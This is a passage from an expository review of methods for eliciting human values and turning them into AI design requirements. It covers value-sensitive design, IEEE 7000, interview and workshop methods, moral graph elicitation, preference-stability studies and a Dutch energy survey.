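Designers can respond by writing requirements about results as well as inputs. Suppose a tester takes 10,000 honest taxpayers from each of two ethnic groups and finds that the network selects 300 from one group and 900 from the other for scrutiny. The network meets the requirement "ethnicity is not an input" but fails the requirement "honest taxpayers in both groups have the same chance of scrutiny, to within one percentage point", because the chances are 3 and 9 per cent. The tester can discover this without understanding how the network works. However, she needs to know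 the taxpayers' ethnicity, which the department may have stopped recording to be fair, and she will find only the kinds of bias she tests for. Umbrello and van de Poel also suggest training the network to be fair as well as effective, which would make bias less likely but would not rule it out.

One of three proposed changes to VSD is to use seven published principles for socially beneficial AI as norms in the hierarchy. The principle of situational fairness would require the tax department to remove irrelevant variables and their proxies. Another principle would require the department to introduce the system in small steps and test it at each one, which is a better defence against emergent bias. The principles about explanation and meaning address opacity, and the department might have to give up some machine-learning techniques to follow them.

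Umbrello and van de Poel also separate the values that a design should *promote* from those that it must *respect*. They take the values to promote from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, and they expect designers to turn these into criteria that the system should meet as far as possible. The values to respect are human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability, which typically become limits that every acceptable design must stay within. The tax department could then recover as much unpaid tax as possible within a fixed limit on unequal scrutiny, but catching more fraud would not make up for breaking that limit.

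Finally, they extend VSD to the whole life of the system. Designers analyse the context, identify values, formulate requirements and build prototypes. After release, they watch for unintended effects and repeat the cycle if the system no longer serves the values it was designed for or affects new ones.

Umbrello and van de Poel apply this process to *Corona Datenspende*, an app that Germany's disease control institute used in 2020 to collect data such as heart rate and sleep from volunteers. Designers can protect privacy to some extent through technical choices, such as replacing names with pseudonyms. But they cannot tell from the code whether employers will make a voluntary app compulsory, or whether people who feel protected will stop keeping their distance. Umbrello and van de Poel therefore recommend trials of increasing size, as with new drugs. Some of these concerns apply more to contact-tracing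 apps than to one that collects health data. The institute had also launched the app before Umbrello and van de Poel analysed it, so the example illustrates their process but doesn't test it.

Software could do some of the monitoring. *Let it RAIN for Social Good* (2022) describes an approach in which designers connect values, norms and requirements through formal *counts-as* statements. One such statement might be "in this house, leaving a hand-set thermostat alone counts as respecting a resident's choice". A program can then check the requirements continually and report how far the system fulfils its stated values. The program would detect an update that made the energy assistant override Ines's thermostat, but not that Ines had stopped touching it because Tom complained whenever she did.

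### A workshop on lung disease

Designers still need a way to get norms and thresholds from the people concerned. Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues, in *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values* (2025), find that the values hierarchy gives little practical guidance on this. They developed a workshop-based method at TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation, and tried it on Aerial, an app for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease with dangerous flare-ups. Aerial estimates the risk of a flare-up from a 12-item questionnaire and measurements of blood oxygen, lung function and temperature. Its advice ranges from breathing techniques to contacting a health professional immediately. Patients may suffer if the app waits too long to send them to the doctor, but sending them too readily adds to the pressure on healthcare.

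The researchers talked to a general practitioner, a GP's assistant, a pharmacist and two patients, and used their experiences to write three short stories about dilemmas with the app. They then held a two-hour pilot workshop with three participants from their own institute. For each story, the participants wrote down how the app should behave and why, then discussed their answers. They disagreed, for example, about whether the app should consider smoking. Smokers who felt judged might hide their habit, but an app that ignored smoking might relieve symptoms without addressing the cause. The participants found it hard to name values, so the researchers did much of the naming themselves and arrived at ten values.

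For the next workshop, the researchers selected patient autonomy, patient well-being and pressure on healthcare. Using the research literature, they broke each value down into *contributors*, measurable factors such as pain, stress and social support. The participants were a pharmacist, a paediatric nurse and a rehabilitation doctor who has COPD herself or himself. In a session planned for two and a half hours, they worked through five tasks:

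1. They each chose the contributors they considered most relevant to the app's advice, then agreed on three as a group.
2. They placed these along an arrow on a large board, leaving wider gaps where one mattered much more than the next.
3. They put coloured chips on a five-point scale for each contributor to mark which advice was acceptable at each level. Green meant care at home without medication, yellow meant medication, and red meant contacting a professional that day.
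4. They reconsidered the advice for combinations. In an earlier pilot, for example, participants had wanted moderate pain treated with medication, unless the patient was not taking medication as prescribed and needed to see a doctor about it.
5. They discussed exceptions, such as a pandemic.

The participants added shortness of breath to the prepared contributors because pain is less typical of COPD. They ranked it in the top three, along with therapy adherence (how well a patient keeps to the treatment). The paper includes lifestyle in the top three in one passage, but states in another that the group left it out because it was too similar to adherence.

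For combinations, the participants decided that the app should give the most serious advice that applied. If any contributor warranted seeing a health professional, the app should recommend one, regardless of the others. This makes a good design requirement, because a tester can enter all 125 combinations of three five-point scales and check the advice for each. But it also puts well-being almost entirely ahead of limiting pressure on healthcare. The participants even agreed that the app should ignore staff shortages. In the pilot, by contrast, someone had remarked that a patient "shouldn't be sent to the doctor for every cough". An insurer, or a patient waiting for an appointment, might also have chosen a different rule.

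Ziegfeld and colleagues recognise that they need more representative participants and more trials. They have not worked out how to turn the discussions into a mathematical model, or how to combine the views of stakeholders who disagree. It is also hard to predict how advice will affect a value over time. For example, a patient may feel more independent when the app recommends care at home, but later feel unsupported.

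### What IEEE 7000 requires

Companies that want a more complete procedure can follow IEEE 7000, a standard for addressing ethical concerns during system design, which the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published in 2021. A project team must describe how the system will operate and whom it will affect, elicit and rank the relevant values, derive requirements from them, and design the system to meet those requirements. The team documents its decisions in a *Value Register*.

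*Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000™* (2022) explains how a team turns values into requirements. The team pairs each core value with a quality that matters in the context and translates the pair into an *Ethical Value Requirement*. It then looks for threats to that requirement and devises controls, which become system requirements. For the energy assistant, the core value might be privacy, and the quality might be confidentiality between residents. The Ethical Value Requirement could be that no resident can use the assistant to find out when another was in her room. Tom's access to the log is a threat, and a possible control is to store no record of who was in which room. The team carries out a more detailed impact assessment if the system is particularly risky or the value is critical, as health is.

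The register numbers every link in this chain, so an engineer who wants to restore the log years later can find out why it was removed. The main difference from van de Poel's hierarchy is the attention to threats, which should encourage developers to consider how a sensible requirement might fail. However, the standard concentrates on early design and offers less guidance on testing prototypes with stakeholders. The register can show that a team chose a control for good reasons, but not that the control works.

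Good records also aren't enough to decide whether an organisation should deploy a system. Van de Wal, Dirksen and colleagues (2026) identify limits to how far VSD can justify a government's binding decision to deploy a data-sharing system. The government has to decide in advance, on behalf of citizens with different values, and answer for the decision afterwards.

### Five requirements for handling values

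Herrmann, Schmid and colleagues argue in *Design Requirements for Value-Critical Systems* (2026) that value-sensitive design (VSD) is effective at eliciting values but weak at putting them into practice. They say it lacks concrete ways to turn values into system properties, offers little help with trade-offs between groups of unequal power, and focuses on the period before release. They propose five requirements for systems that depend heavily on alignment with stakeholders' values, such as those for credit scoring or health tracking.

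| Requirement | What it could mean for the energy assistant |
|---|---|
| Capture the diversity of stakeholders' values | Keep a profile for each resident and consider the neighbour too |
| Represent values explicitly and traceably | Record which value each heating rule serves and what the residents mean by it |
| Support the negotiation of trade-offs | Let the residents compare the effects of heating at four and at seven |
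| Evaluate how the system's behaviour realises values | Measure the kitchen temperature at breakfast and ask Ruth whether she is comfortable |
| Adapt the system as values change | Let the residents revise their profiles when a baby arrives |

Several of these requirements overlap with the methods above. The values hierarchy and the Value Register both make values explicit and traceable, although Herrmann and colleagues want stakeholders to define the values themselves rather than leave the interpretation to designers. The TNO workshop supports negotiation. Umbrello and van de Poel's monitoring partly meets the last requirement, but Herrmann and colleagues also want stakeholders to keep redefining their values after release. Herrmann and colleagues discuss neither the hierarchy nor the proposal to extend VSD over a system's whole life, so their criticism of VSD is somewhat too strong.

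Requiring teams to evaluate behaviour is a useful addition to a value hierarchy, because a system can fail to uphold its intended values even when every rule can be traced to one of them. Herrmann and colleagues recommend combining measurements with surveys or interviews. They also want evaluators to state which interpretation of a value they are measuring, since some definitions of fairness are incompatible. The tax department, for example, would have to say whether it was comparing scrutiny among honest taxpayers only or among all taxpayers.

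The paper suggests grouping stakeholders by value profiles that can be revised, so that designers can capture diversity without studying every individual. Broad groups may hide important differences, but any group can be divided further, and the paper gives no rule for when to stop. It also does not apply the five requirements to an actual system. In van de Poel's terms, they are closer to norms than to design requirements, because a tester would first have to decide what counts as supporting negotiation.

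### How often projects reach a technical result

In the review by Cociancig and Heuer, 16 of the 37 studies of AI systems left out at least one of the three investigations, though not necessarily the technical one. The other 21 may not all have built something, because examining an existing product also counts as a technical investigation. These figures suggest a gap between value analysis and technical work, but they don't show how many projects ended with a system tested against its values.

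VSD researchers have produced working software, including the cookie manager for Mozilla. But in the more recent studies described so far, the value work mostly stopped before reaching that stage. The Rostock researchers' four devices for dementia care and the four AI systems for prayer were only descriptions, and the tax department's fraud detector was imaginary. Aerial is a real app, but its developers had described it by 2013, long before the TNO workshops. Ziegfeld and colleagues simplified its advice into three categories for the exercise and report no change to the app as a result.

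## How to elicit reasons and not only stated values

People may find it hard to name their values, as the participants in the TNO workshop did, but a questionnaire gives them the names. Suppose the makers of the energy assistant ask the three residents to rate comfort, cost, self-determination and fairness from one to five. Each resident can finish in a minute, and a program can immediately turn the answers into profiles.

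However, Ruth can give all four values a five, because rating one highly doesn't require her to rate another lower. She has to choose between comfort and cost only when she learns what an extra degree would add to the bill. She might also put cost first on a normal evening and comfort first when she has flu, but the form has only one box for each value. Tom and Ines may both give fairness a five even though Tom means that people should pay for the heat they use and Ines means that all three should have an equal say.

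People can mean very different things when they name the same value. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes three values that people might all call honesty. One person qualifies every claim to match the evidence behind it. Another chooses words carefully so that the listener won't misunderstand, and invites a reply. A third tries to speak in a way that feels true to herself, even when this is difficult. A medical chatbot that hedged every claim might satisfy the first person but seem evasive to the third.

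VSD researchers usually start from a specific case and ask people for the reasons behind their judgement, rather than asking them to define their terms. They do this because, as Friedman and colleagues warn, people cannot directly reflect on some of their ideas about things like trust and privacy.

### The value-oriented interview

In a value-oriented interview, the interviewer typically begins by asking whether a certain system feature is all right or not all right. Friedman and colleagues give the example of an older person who objects to a video surveillance system. When the interviewer asks why, she explains that she doesn't mind her family knowing that she has visitors, because then they won't worry that she is alone, but she doesn't want them to know who the visitors are. When the interviewer asks why again, she says that she might have a new friend and that this would be none of their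 business.

Her first answer shows a value tension between wanting to reassure her family and wanting to keep something from them. Her second shows that the competing value is privacy. Together, the answers suggest a system that reports that someone has called without showing who it is. If she had only rated privacy five out of five, the designers might have removed the camera, and her family would have lost that reassurance.

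When someone has trouble weighing two concerns, the interviewer can describe two people who disagree, each for a stated reason, and ask which one the interviewee resembles more and why. Interviewers can also ask about a value indirectly, through a hypothetical situation, an everyday event or something the person has just done, but they have to work out beforehand what the value involves. To study informed consent, for example, a researcher could ask a man who has just accepted a website's cookies what he thought would happen and whether he could have refused. His answers would bear on comprehension and voluntariness, even if he never used either word.

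A *changed case* tests whether a stated reason supports the judgement. The interviewer alters one fact and asks for the judgement again. In a 1997 study of adolescents' views on copying software, Friedman varied the number of copies and asked about copying for personal use, for friends and for sale. Suppose a boy says that copying is wrong because the programmers lose money. He should object less if the company gives the program away. If his answer stays the same, he probably has another reason, such as a belief that people should never copy other people's work.

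An invented conversation with Tom shows how these questions work together. The interviewer asks whether it is all right for the assistant to heat the house at seven, when electricity is expensive. "No," says Tom. "I care about keeping costs down." She asks why that matters to him here. "Because the bill comes to me," he says, "and nobody else ever looks at it." She then asks him to suppose that the three of them split the bill. "Then it's all right, I suppose," he says. "If Ruth wants the kitchen warm and pays her share, that's up to her." Finally, she asks him to suppose instead that he still pays for everything but the price at seven falls by half. "That's better," he says, "but it would still annoy me."

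A questionnaire would have put cost at the top of Tom's profile, but his reason is largely fairness. He minds paying for heat that other people choose. The assistant's makers could therefore help him by splitting the bill, without making Ruth's kitchen colder. Tom was talking about a hypothetical bill, though, and he may still complain about the price once the others pay their share.

### Sorting the reasons

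After thirty such conversations, researchers have hundreds of differently worded reasons. They sort these reasons with a coding manual, whose categories come partly from the answers and partly from an analysis of the subject.

Friedman and colleagues quote from the manual for the study of cameras in a public plaza. The manual defines an appeal to privacy as a claim or right to determine what information about oneself reaches others. It divides these appeals into private content, legitimate use, anonymity and control. Someone who accepts filming as long as the camera doesn't capture individual people is appealing to anonymity. Property is a separate category that covers tangible things, such as the university's land, and intangible things, such as a person's own image. Another category covers arguments from existing technology, such as the remark that anybody could put a camera there. People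 use such arguments as reasons when they judge the cameras, even though the arguments aren't values.

So two people who both say "privacy" can be placed in different subcategories, which a rating would miss. But the work is slow, and analysts still have to interpret what people say. "It's my image" might be about property, privacy or both, and an analyst who read only Tom's first answer would classify it under cost. A coding manual helps analysts treat such remarks consistently and lets outsiders challenge the rules, but the speaker might still disagree with the result.

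### Unfinished stories and group work

Interviews are harder when the technology doesn't exist yet. Liao and Muller (2019), in *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions*, propose giving people an unfinished story about a future system and asking them to complete it. In one story, two parents returning to work need a part-time nanny for their baby. On a website that sells robot nannies, they copy the specifications their friends chose and begin to adapt them. The story breaks off as they consider attributes such as personality, skin colour and gender.

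The researchers stopped the story at this point because shopping is familiar and forces people to make choices. They mentioned the friends' specifications to encourage participants to compare their own values with other people's. Six volunteers took part in interviews and writing tasks. The interviews were better at bringing out the reasoning behind a choice, including priorities and conflicts, because the researcher could ask follow-up questions. In writing, participants were more willing to explore what happened afterwards. For example, a parent might write that the child came to prefer the robot's company, a consequence an interviewer might not think to ask about.

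Some of the resulting values, such as trust and accountability, were already on VSD's list. Others were specific to childcare, including family traditions and the child's social development. Participants also rejected choices that the researchers had assumed they would have to make. Another story asked whether the owner of an apple orchard should use robots or migrant workers. One suggestion was to employ people for the most expensive varieties and robots for the rest, an answer that a questionnaire with only two options could not have recorded.

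Liao and Muller also held a short group workshop. They expected the group to have difficulty reconciling different specifications, so they changed the task from designing one nanny to listing the features that the website should let customers choose. This pooled the participants' values without requiring them to settle a value tension.

In group deliberation, as in the TNO workshop, people do have to respond to one another's reasons. A discussion can also correct false assumptions. Tom may not know that Ruth's hands get too cold to type, and once she tells him, he may reconsider the seven o'clock heating. But people don't always speak freely in front of others. If Tom pays the bills, Ines may accept his plan just to avoid an argument, and the researchers may mistake this for agreement. Story completion keeps each person's contribution separate, so it is safer for estimating individual profiles,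 while deliberation is more useful when a household needs a common rule. Liao and Muller's study is too small to show how much the format matters.

### Ethical theories as prompts

Asking "why?" only brings out reasons that have already occurred to the person. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* tests whether ethical theories can prompt people to think of more, in a study of 71 master's students in information systems. Twenty-four students analysed an imaginary smart teddy bear, 12 analysed an imaginary app for bicycle couriers, and 35 worked in pairs on a real telemedicine platform. The students had about six hours of teaching on three ethical theories, then applied each theory to their product.

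| Theory | What the students considered | Ideas about values or virtues | Distinct values and virtues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | The consequences of widespread use for direct and indirect stakeholders | 583 | 78 |
| Virtue ethics | The effects on people's character | 386 | 79 |
| Deontology | Personal principles that they would want as universal laws and that the product might support or harm | 295 | 74 |

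Utilitarianism produced the most ideas and covered economic and technical values best, but the students often named values that are already prominent in public debate, such as health and privacy. Virtue ethics led them furthest from these familiar values and brought out 44 of the 47 virtues in the study. Some of the ideas were quite subtle. For example, a child might become less courageous because the teddy bear is always there, and doctors might become more considerate through longer video sessions with patients. Deontology often led students to name privacy again, but it also drew their attention to freedom and equality.

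All three theories left gaps. About half of the ideas concerned the well-being or development of individuals, and only about a tenth were purely social. The environment was almost absent. The main text reports only one environmental value, a greener city thanks to bicycle deliveries, although the appendix records that a quarter of those who studied the teddy bear mentioned environmental protection. Nobody mentioned it for the telemedicine platform.

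The order of the exercises may explain some of the differences. Deontology came last, and the researchers intended it partly as a chance to re-evaluate earlier values, so some repetition was likely. Order probably doesn't explain why utilitarianism produced the most ideas, because it also did so in a pilot study in which different people used different theories. The study didn't compare students who used a theory with students who used none, so it can't show how much any theory added to ordinary reflection. The students also had to imagine what couriers, children and patients would care about, so the method is better suited to a conceptual investigation than to finding out what those people value.

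### A chatbot that asks for reasons

Most projects don't have time to interview hundreds of people. In an early attempt to solve this problem, Klingefjord and colleagues used a chatbot to interview 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. They call their method *moral graph elicitation*. The chatbot ran on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, which also supported the research.

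The researchers start from the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea that values are criteria people use in choosing that are not merely instrumental. Suppose you want a restaurant for dinner with an old friend that is open and quiet enough for an intimate conversation. You need it to be open for practical reasons, but you want intimacy because it is part of what you value about the friendship. The chatbot's task is to find out what people pay attention to for this second kind of reason.

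Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might put to a chatbot. A Christian girl was considering an abortion, a parent had a ten-year-old who refused to do his homework, and a third person wanted to know what weapons rioters had used on 6 January 2021, when a crowd attacked the US Capitol. The interviewing chatbot asked what an AI system should consider when answering, and could follow up in several ways:

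- It could ask what the participant pays attention to in similar choices.
- If the participant offered a slogan or a rule, it could ask what good thing the rule protects.
- It could ask for a story about a time when the participant lived by the value.
- If no story came to mind, it could ask about someone the participant admires and what that person would pay attention to.

The chatbot then summarised the answers on a *values card*, which has a title, a short description and a list of things to attend to. Participants could edit the card until they were satisfied. About 97 per cent ended up with a card, including people who had started with slogans such as "Abortion is murder".

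The cards can make a disagreement look smaller than the usual labels do. On the abortion question, a person who names freedom may want the chatbot to encourage the girl to make her own choice without pushing an agenda, while a person who names tradition may want it to help her find older people whose experience could give her perspective. A chatbot could do both, even though freedom and tradition sound like opposites.

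When values still competed, the researchers asked participants which value was *wiser* in a given context. By their definition, a person considers value A wiser than value B if she no longer needs B in that context after learning to choose by A. For example, A might clarify what was important about B or balance it with something else. GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether each person had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting *moral graph* had 85 values and 100 arrows.

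They ranked the values with PageRank, which takes account of chains of arrows. If participants think A is wiser than B, and D is wiser than A, then the support for A over B also counts in favour of D. The researchers hoped this would help good but uncommon ideas to rise. They tested it with 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The value these participants expressed most often was "informed autonomy". As the researchers added more people's judgements, it rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in a simple count of votes. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one value on one subject.

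About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented, and a similar share thought their value's final position was fair. They also rated the process above two online consultations that the researchers ran for comparison, in which people voted on short statements. But people can be satisfied with a summary that leaves out something important. The stories are a bigger concern. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each change of value look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants may have agreed because the story was persuasive. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Showing other people a story about the opposite change would help to measure it.

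The graph also doesn't replace individual profiles, because it records what most participants considered wiser but not how strongly Ruth, for example, would weigh one card against another. At the time of publication, the researchers didn't yet know whether people would prefer a model trained on such a graph.

### Do people's reasons explain their choices?

All these methods assume that people's stated reasons are related to their choices. This assumption draws support from Scheffler's view that valuing something means, in part, giving it weight in deliberation. If Ruth never considers comfort in decisions that affect it, an interviewer has reason to doubt that she values it.

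The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that people often reach moral judgements by intuition and make up the reasons afterwards. Ruth might dislike heating at four because it was Tom's idea, but mention the cold kitchen because that sounds more reasonable. She could even believe it herself. If the assistant then gave comfort a high weight because of her stated reason, it would misjudge her the next time Tom suggested something warm.

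The two views could each be right about some judgements, but they have different implications for how reliable elicitation is. If people weigh reasons, they should usually make the same choice when given the same facts again, unless the considerations are closely balanced. If people decide by intuition and find reasons afterwards, a passing mood could also change their choice.

### Asking the same question again

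Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested how often people change their answers when asked repeatedly which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, the patients differed in years of life gained, number of elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, hours they could work after the transplant, and weight. Participants answered 60 questions per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered to make the repeats harder to recognise.

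The researchers measured stability as the percentage of times a participant gave her more frequent answer to a repeated question. Someone who picked the same patient eight times out of ten was 80 per cent stable, and the lowest possible score was 50. Almost everyone agreed on the answers to three of the repeated questions, and stability on these was at least 99 per cent. On the three controversial questions, it averaged between 86 and 88 per cent. Only five of the 52 participants in the analysis answered each of the six questions the same way every time.

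Haste doesn't seem to explain this. On the controversial questions, participants took longer on average when they departed from their usual choice. Having to compare many features doesn't explain it either, because one of the easy questions had five differences between the patients, as many as the hard ones.

The best explanation in the data was that some decisions were close. For each participant, the researchers estimated a weight βⱼ for every feature j from that person's choices. If pⱼᴬ and pⱼᴮ are the values of the feature for patients A and B, the difference in priority between the patients is:

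|Σⱼ βⱼpⱼᴬ − Σⱼ βⱼpⱼᴮ|

Suppose a participant gives one point for each dependent and a tenth of a point for each year of life gained. A patient with two dependents and ten years to gain scores 3, and a patient with one dependent and 21 years to gain scores 3.1. The scores are so close that the participant might choose either. On the controversial questions, people's choices were more stable when the difference was larger, with a rank correlation of 0.54. Part of this correlation may come from the method, because the researchers estimated the weights from the same choices, and someone who keeps switching between two patients will appear to give them similar priority.

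They also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Predictions from two models of the same person matched about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for models of different people. This gap may understate how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers, because the models of different people were trained on all of each person's sessions, while the models of the same person were each trained on only one. For an artificial decision-maker that followed fixed rules perfectly, predictions from different sessions' models matched about 89 per cent of the time. The gap between 80 and 89 is better evidence that people changed how they decided.

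This pattern fits Scheffler's account quite well, since people who weigh considerations should be consistent in clear cases and waver in close ones. But it doesn't refute Haidt, because answers would also be stable when intuitions are strong and less so when they are weak. The researchers didn't ask participants for reasons in these studies, so the weights may describe how people choose without describing how they think.

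In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two participants changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents matter when the interviewer asked for their reasons. This suggests that giving reasons can do more than justify a decision already made. A third participant had said that the hours a patient could work should not matter, but while comparing two patients, began to treat them as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. This participant may have been drawn to one patient first and then found a respectable reason to count working hours. Others had no clear strategy or wanted more information before committing themselves.

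This means that an interview can change the profile it is supposed to record. If Tom realises during the interview that he cares about fairness more than cost, his new answer may represent him better than his old one. But he may also have been agreeing with the interviewer, so a designer can't assume that the last answer is the best.

Repeating questions helps distinguish a lasting change from a momentary one. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes another series of kidney decisions, in which six questions with varying numbers of trade-offs recur within and across sessions. Someone who switches back and forth within an hour is probably undecided, while someone who chooses one patient throughout the first week and the other throughout the second may have changed her mind.

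Boerstler and colleagues consider a single survey adequate when people are likely to have clear preferences or when 80 to 90 per cent stability is good enough. For difficult decisions with serious consequences, they recommend asking the same people again. Their few participants were mostly American and had no stake in the outcome, so doctors' or kidney patients' answers might be more or less stable. Designers also can't easily avoid the unstable questions, because they learn the most about where a person draws the line from close decisions, which are the ones people waver on. Some people may waver because they are indifferent between the two patients, but the result still matters to those patients.

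A researcher can better test whether a stated reason is genuine by changing the case, ideally to one the person hasn't heard before. Repeating the question isn't enough, since someone can give the same invented reason every week. Two weeks after the first interview, the researcher could ask Tom about a plan that raises his own share of the bill but makes everyone pay for the heat they choose. If he cares mainly about fairness, he should accept it. If he refuses, the assistant's makers should hesitate to move cost from first place in his profile.

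## How a profile is estimated from choices and written reasons

In the spring of 2020, Súdwest-Fryslân, a municipality in the north of the Netherlands, asked its residents what mattered to them in future energy policy decisions. Earlier sustainable energy projects had met public resistance, and the municipality hoped to avoid this by involving residents. Nobody could interview all 1,376 participants and return two weeks later with a changed case, so the participants made choices online and typed their reasons. Liscio and colleagues used these answers to test ways for a program to estimate each participant's profile.

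### The survey

Each participant divided 100 points among six policies that 45 citizens had helped to develop. On average, participants gave 29 points to having the municipality take the lead, 22 to having residents generate their own energy, 15 to concentrating large-scale generation in a few places, 13 to investing in storage, 9 to leaving things to the market and 5 to becoming a major energy supplier for the Netherlands.

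Participants could then write a motivation for each policy they had given points to. In total, 876 participants wrote 3,229 motivations. Four annotators marked the value-related words in these texts and agreed on a list of 18 values. Liscio and colleagues kept five: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership (clarity about who is in charge), cooperation, and self-determination.

They made this cut to keep the demonstration manageable, and their methods also work with longer lists. They kept only values with at least 250 mentions, so they excluded the fair distribution of benefits and burdens, which had 185. A resident who cared mainly about who pays, as Tom does, would therefore get a profile without fairness in it. The researchers also dropped "necessity", which had 431 mentions, because they did not think it was a well-formulated value.

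### From points to a ranking

The set V of five values is the same for every resident, so estimating a resident's value system ⟨V, R⟩ means finding the ranking R. The points a resident gave to the six policies form a list, C. To relate these points to the values, the researchers use a *value-option matrix*, VO, with a row for each value and a column for each policy. Each cell contains 1 if the value is relevant to the policy for that resident, and 0 otherwise.

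The researchers did not ask residents to fill in a matrix, so they started everyone with the same one. Each cell pairs a value with a policy, and gets a 1 if at least 20 motivations in the whole survey mention that value in support of that policy. The numbers in brackets show how many motivations did so.

| | Municipality leads | Residents do it themselves | Market decides | A few large sites | Storage | Major supplier |
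|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 1 (90) | 1 (85) | 1 (102) | 1 (85) | 1 (89) | 1 (58) |
| Nature and landscape | 1 (50) | 1 (29) | 0 (11) | 1 (269) | 1 (27) | 1 (47) |
| Leadership | 1 (349) | 1 (40) | 1 (42) | 0 (13) | 0 (11) | 0 (3) |
| Cooperation | 1 (80) | 1 (131) | 1 (35) | 0 (17) | 0 (13) | 1 (31) |
| Self-determination | 1 (35) | 1 (305) | 0 (7) | 0 (8) | 1 (20) | 0 (16) |

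Multiplying the matrix by the points gives a list of scores, U:

U = VO × C

Each value's score is therefore the sum of the points the resident gave to policies for which that value has a 1. In the paper's example, a resident divides the points 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20, in the order of the columns. Call her Femke. Nature and landscape has a 1 in every column except the market's, so it scores 10 + 20 + 20 + 0 + 20 = 70. From the top row to the bottom, the scores are 100, 70, 60, 80 and 30, which gives this ranking:

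cost-effectiveness ≻ cooperation ≻ nature and landscape ≻ leadership ≻ self-determination

However, Femke's points did not affect which value came first. Cost-effectiveness has a 1 in every column, so it gets all 100 points no matter how a resident divides them, and no other value can score more. Even a resident who never considered money would get a profile with cost-effectiveness at the top, alone or tied.

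The first two columns contain only 1s, so points for those policies raise all five scores equally and cannot affect their order. On average, residents gave these two policies more than half of their points. Someone who gave all 100 points to the municipality would get a five-way tie. Motivations for that policy mention leadership 349 times and self-determination only 35 times, but a matrix of 1s and 0s cannot represent that difference.

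Liscio and colleagues suggest that the starting point could instead be an earlier consultation, residents' own reports of their priorities, policymakers' estimates, or separate matrices for demographic groups. Any of these might remove the automatic win for cost-effectiveness, but the researchers tested only the shared matrix.

### How a written reason overrides a choice

The paper compares five methods:

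- *Choices only* (C) ranks the values by their scores in U, as above.
- *Motivations only* (M) ignores the points. It counts how many of a resident's motivations mention each value, and ranks the values by that count.
- *Motivations as tie-breakers* (TB) starts from the choice ranking. If two values tie and the resident's motivations mention only one of them, that value moves ahead.
- *Motivations over choices* (MC) applies when a resident mentions a value that the choice ranking places below others she didn't mention. For the policy she was explaining, it changes the cells of those higher values to 0, then recalculates the scores.
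- *Motivations for one policy only* (MO) compares the reasons for different policies. If a resident backs the municipality for the sake of leadership and residents' projects for the sake of self-determination, it stops counting self-determination towards the municipality and leadership towards residents' projects.

MC changes the rankings the most. It relies on Scheffler's view of valuing, so if Femke explains a choice without mentioning cost, Liscio and colleagues infer that cost was not relevant to her in that choice and that the shared matrix was wrong about her.

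Suppose Femke wrote two motivations. She gave 30 points to the market because "companies know how to run big projects, so let them take charge", which an annotator would label as leadership. She gave 20 points to a few large sites because "otherwise we'll see turbines on every horizon", which is about nature and landscape. Her choice ranking puts cost-effectiveness and cooperation above both of these values. MC therefore changes the cells for cost-effectiveness and cooperation to 0 in the market column, and the cell for cost-effectiveness to 0 in the column for large sites, where cooperation already has a 0. Cost-effectiveness falls from 100 to 50 and cooperation from 80 to 50, while the other scores stay the same:

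nature and landscape ≻ leadership ≻ cost-effectiveness ∼ cooperation ≻ self-determination

Femke's two sentences have moved cost-effectiveness from first place to joint third. Motivations alone would give a coarser ranking, with nature and leadership tied at the top and the other three values tied below them. The points add detail, but some of it is doubtful. Femke gave more points to the policy she supported because of leadership than to the one she supported because of nature. Nature ranks above leadership only because the shared matrix also credits it with the 20 points she gave, without explanation, to becoming a major supplier.

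MC also never raises the score of the value a resident mentions. In the paper's example, a resident supports storage for the sake of cooperation, but the shared matrix has a 0 for cooperation in that column and a 1 for cost-effectiveness. MC changes the 1 to a 0 and leaves the 0 for cooperation unchanged, so cooperation gets none of the points even though it was the resident's reason. MO also works by removing 1s. After the researchers combined the methods, the average resident's matrix had about 16 of its original 21 ones left. They warn that this loss could become a problem if the matrix were sparser or if a municipality used the methods in repeated consultations.

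### Comparing the rankings with human judgement

The researchers tested each method separately, along with a combination that applied MO, then MC, then TB. They recruited two judges who knew about values and this survey but weren't told how the methods worked. The judges read a participant's choices and motivations and compared up to four pairs of values. For each pair, they decided which value the participant ranked higher or whether the two were equal, unless they thought there was too little information.

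Of 1,047 answers, 281 were "I do not know". The judges gave definite answers to the same comparison 269 times, but agreed on only 122 of these, or 45 per cent. Their *kappa*, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.247, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. This counts as "fair" on a common scale, but two informed people who read the same few sentences still often disagreed about what the writer cared about more.

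On the 122 comparisons where the judges agreed, the combined method matched them 2.64 times as often as choices alone. Choices alone can therefore have matched at most 46 of the 122, hardly better than picking one of the three possible answers at random. The researchers had selected pairs from rankings that differed between methods, which saved the judges from comparing values on which every method agreed. The ratio therefore applies to disputed pairs and would probably be smaller across whole profiles.

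An earlier version of the study, *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System* (Siebert, Liscio and colleagues, 2022), used the same survey and judges and reported a higher ratio, 3.31. One possible reason is that its matrix had a 1 for cooperation in the column for large sites, although only 17 motivations supported it and 20 were required. The later matrix has a 0 there. If a single cell can make that much difference, the exact size of the improvement isn't very informative.

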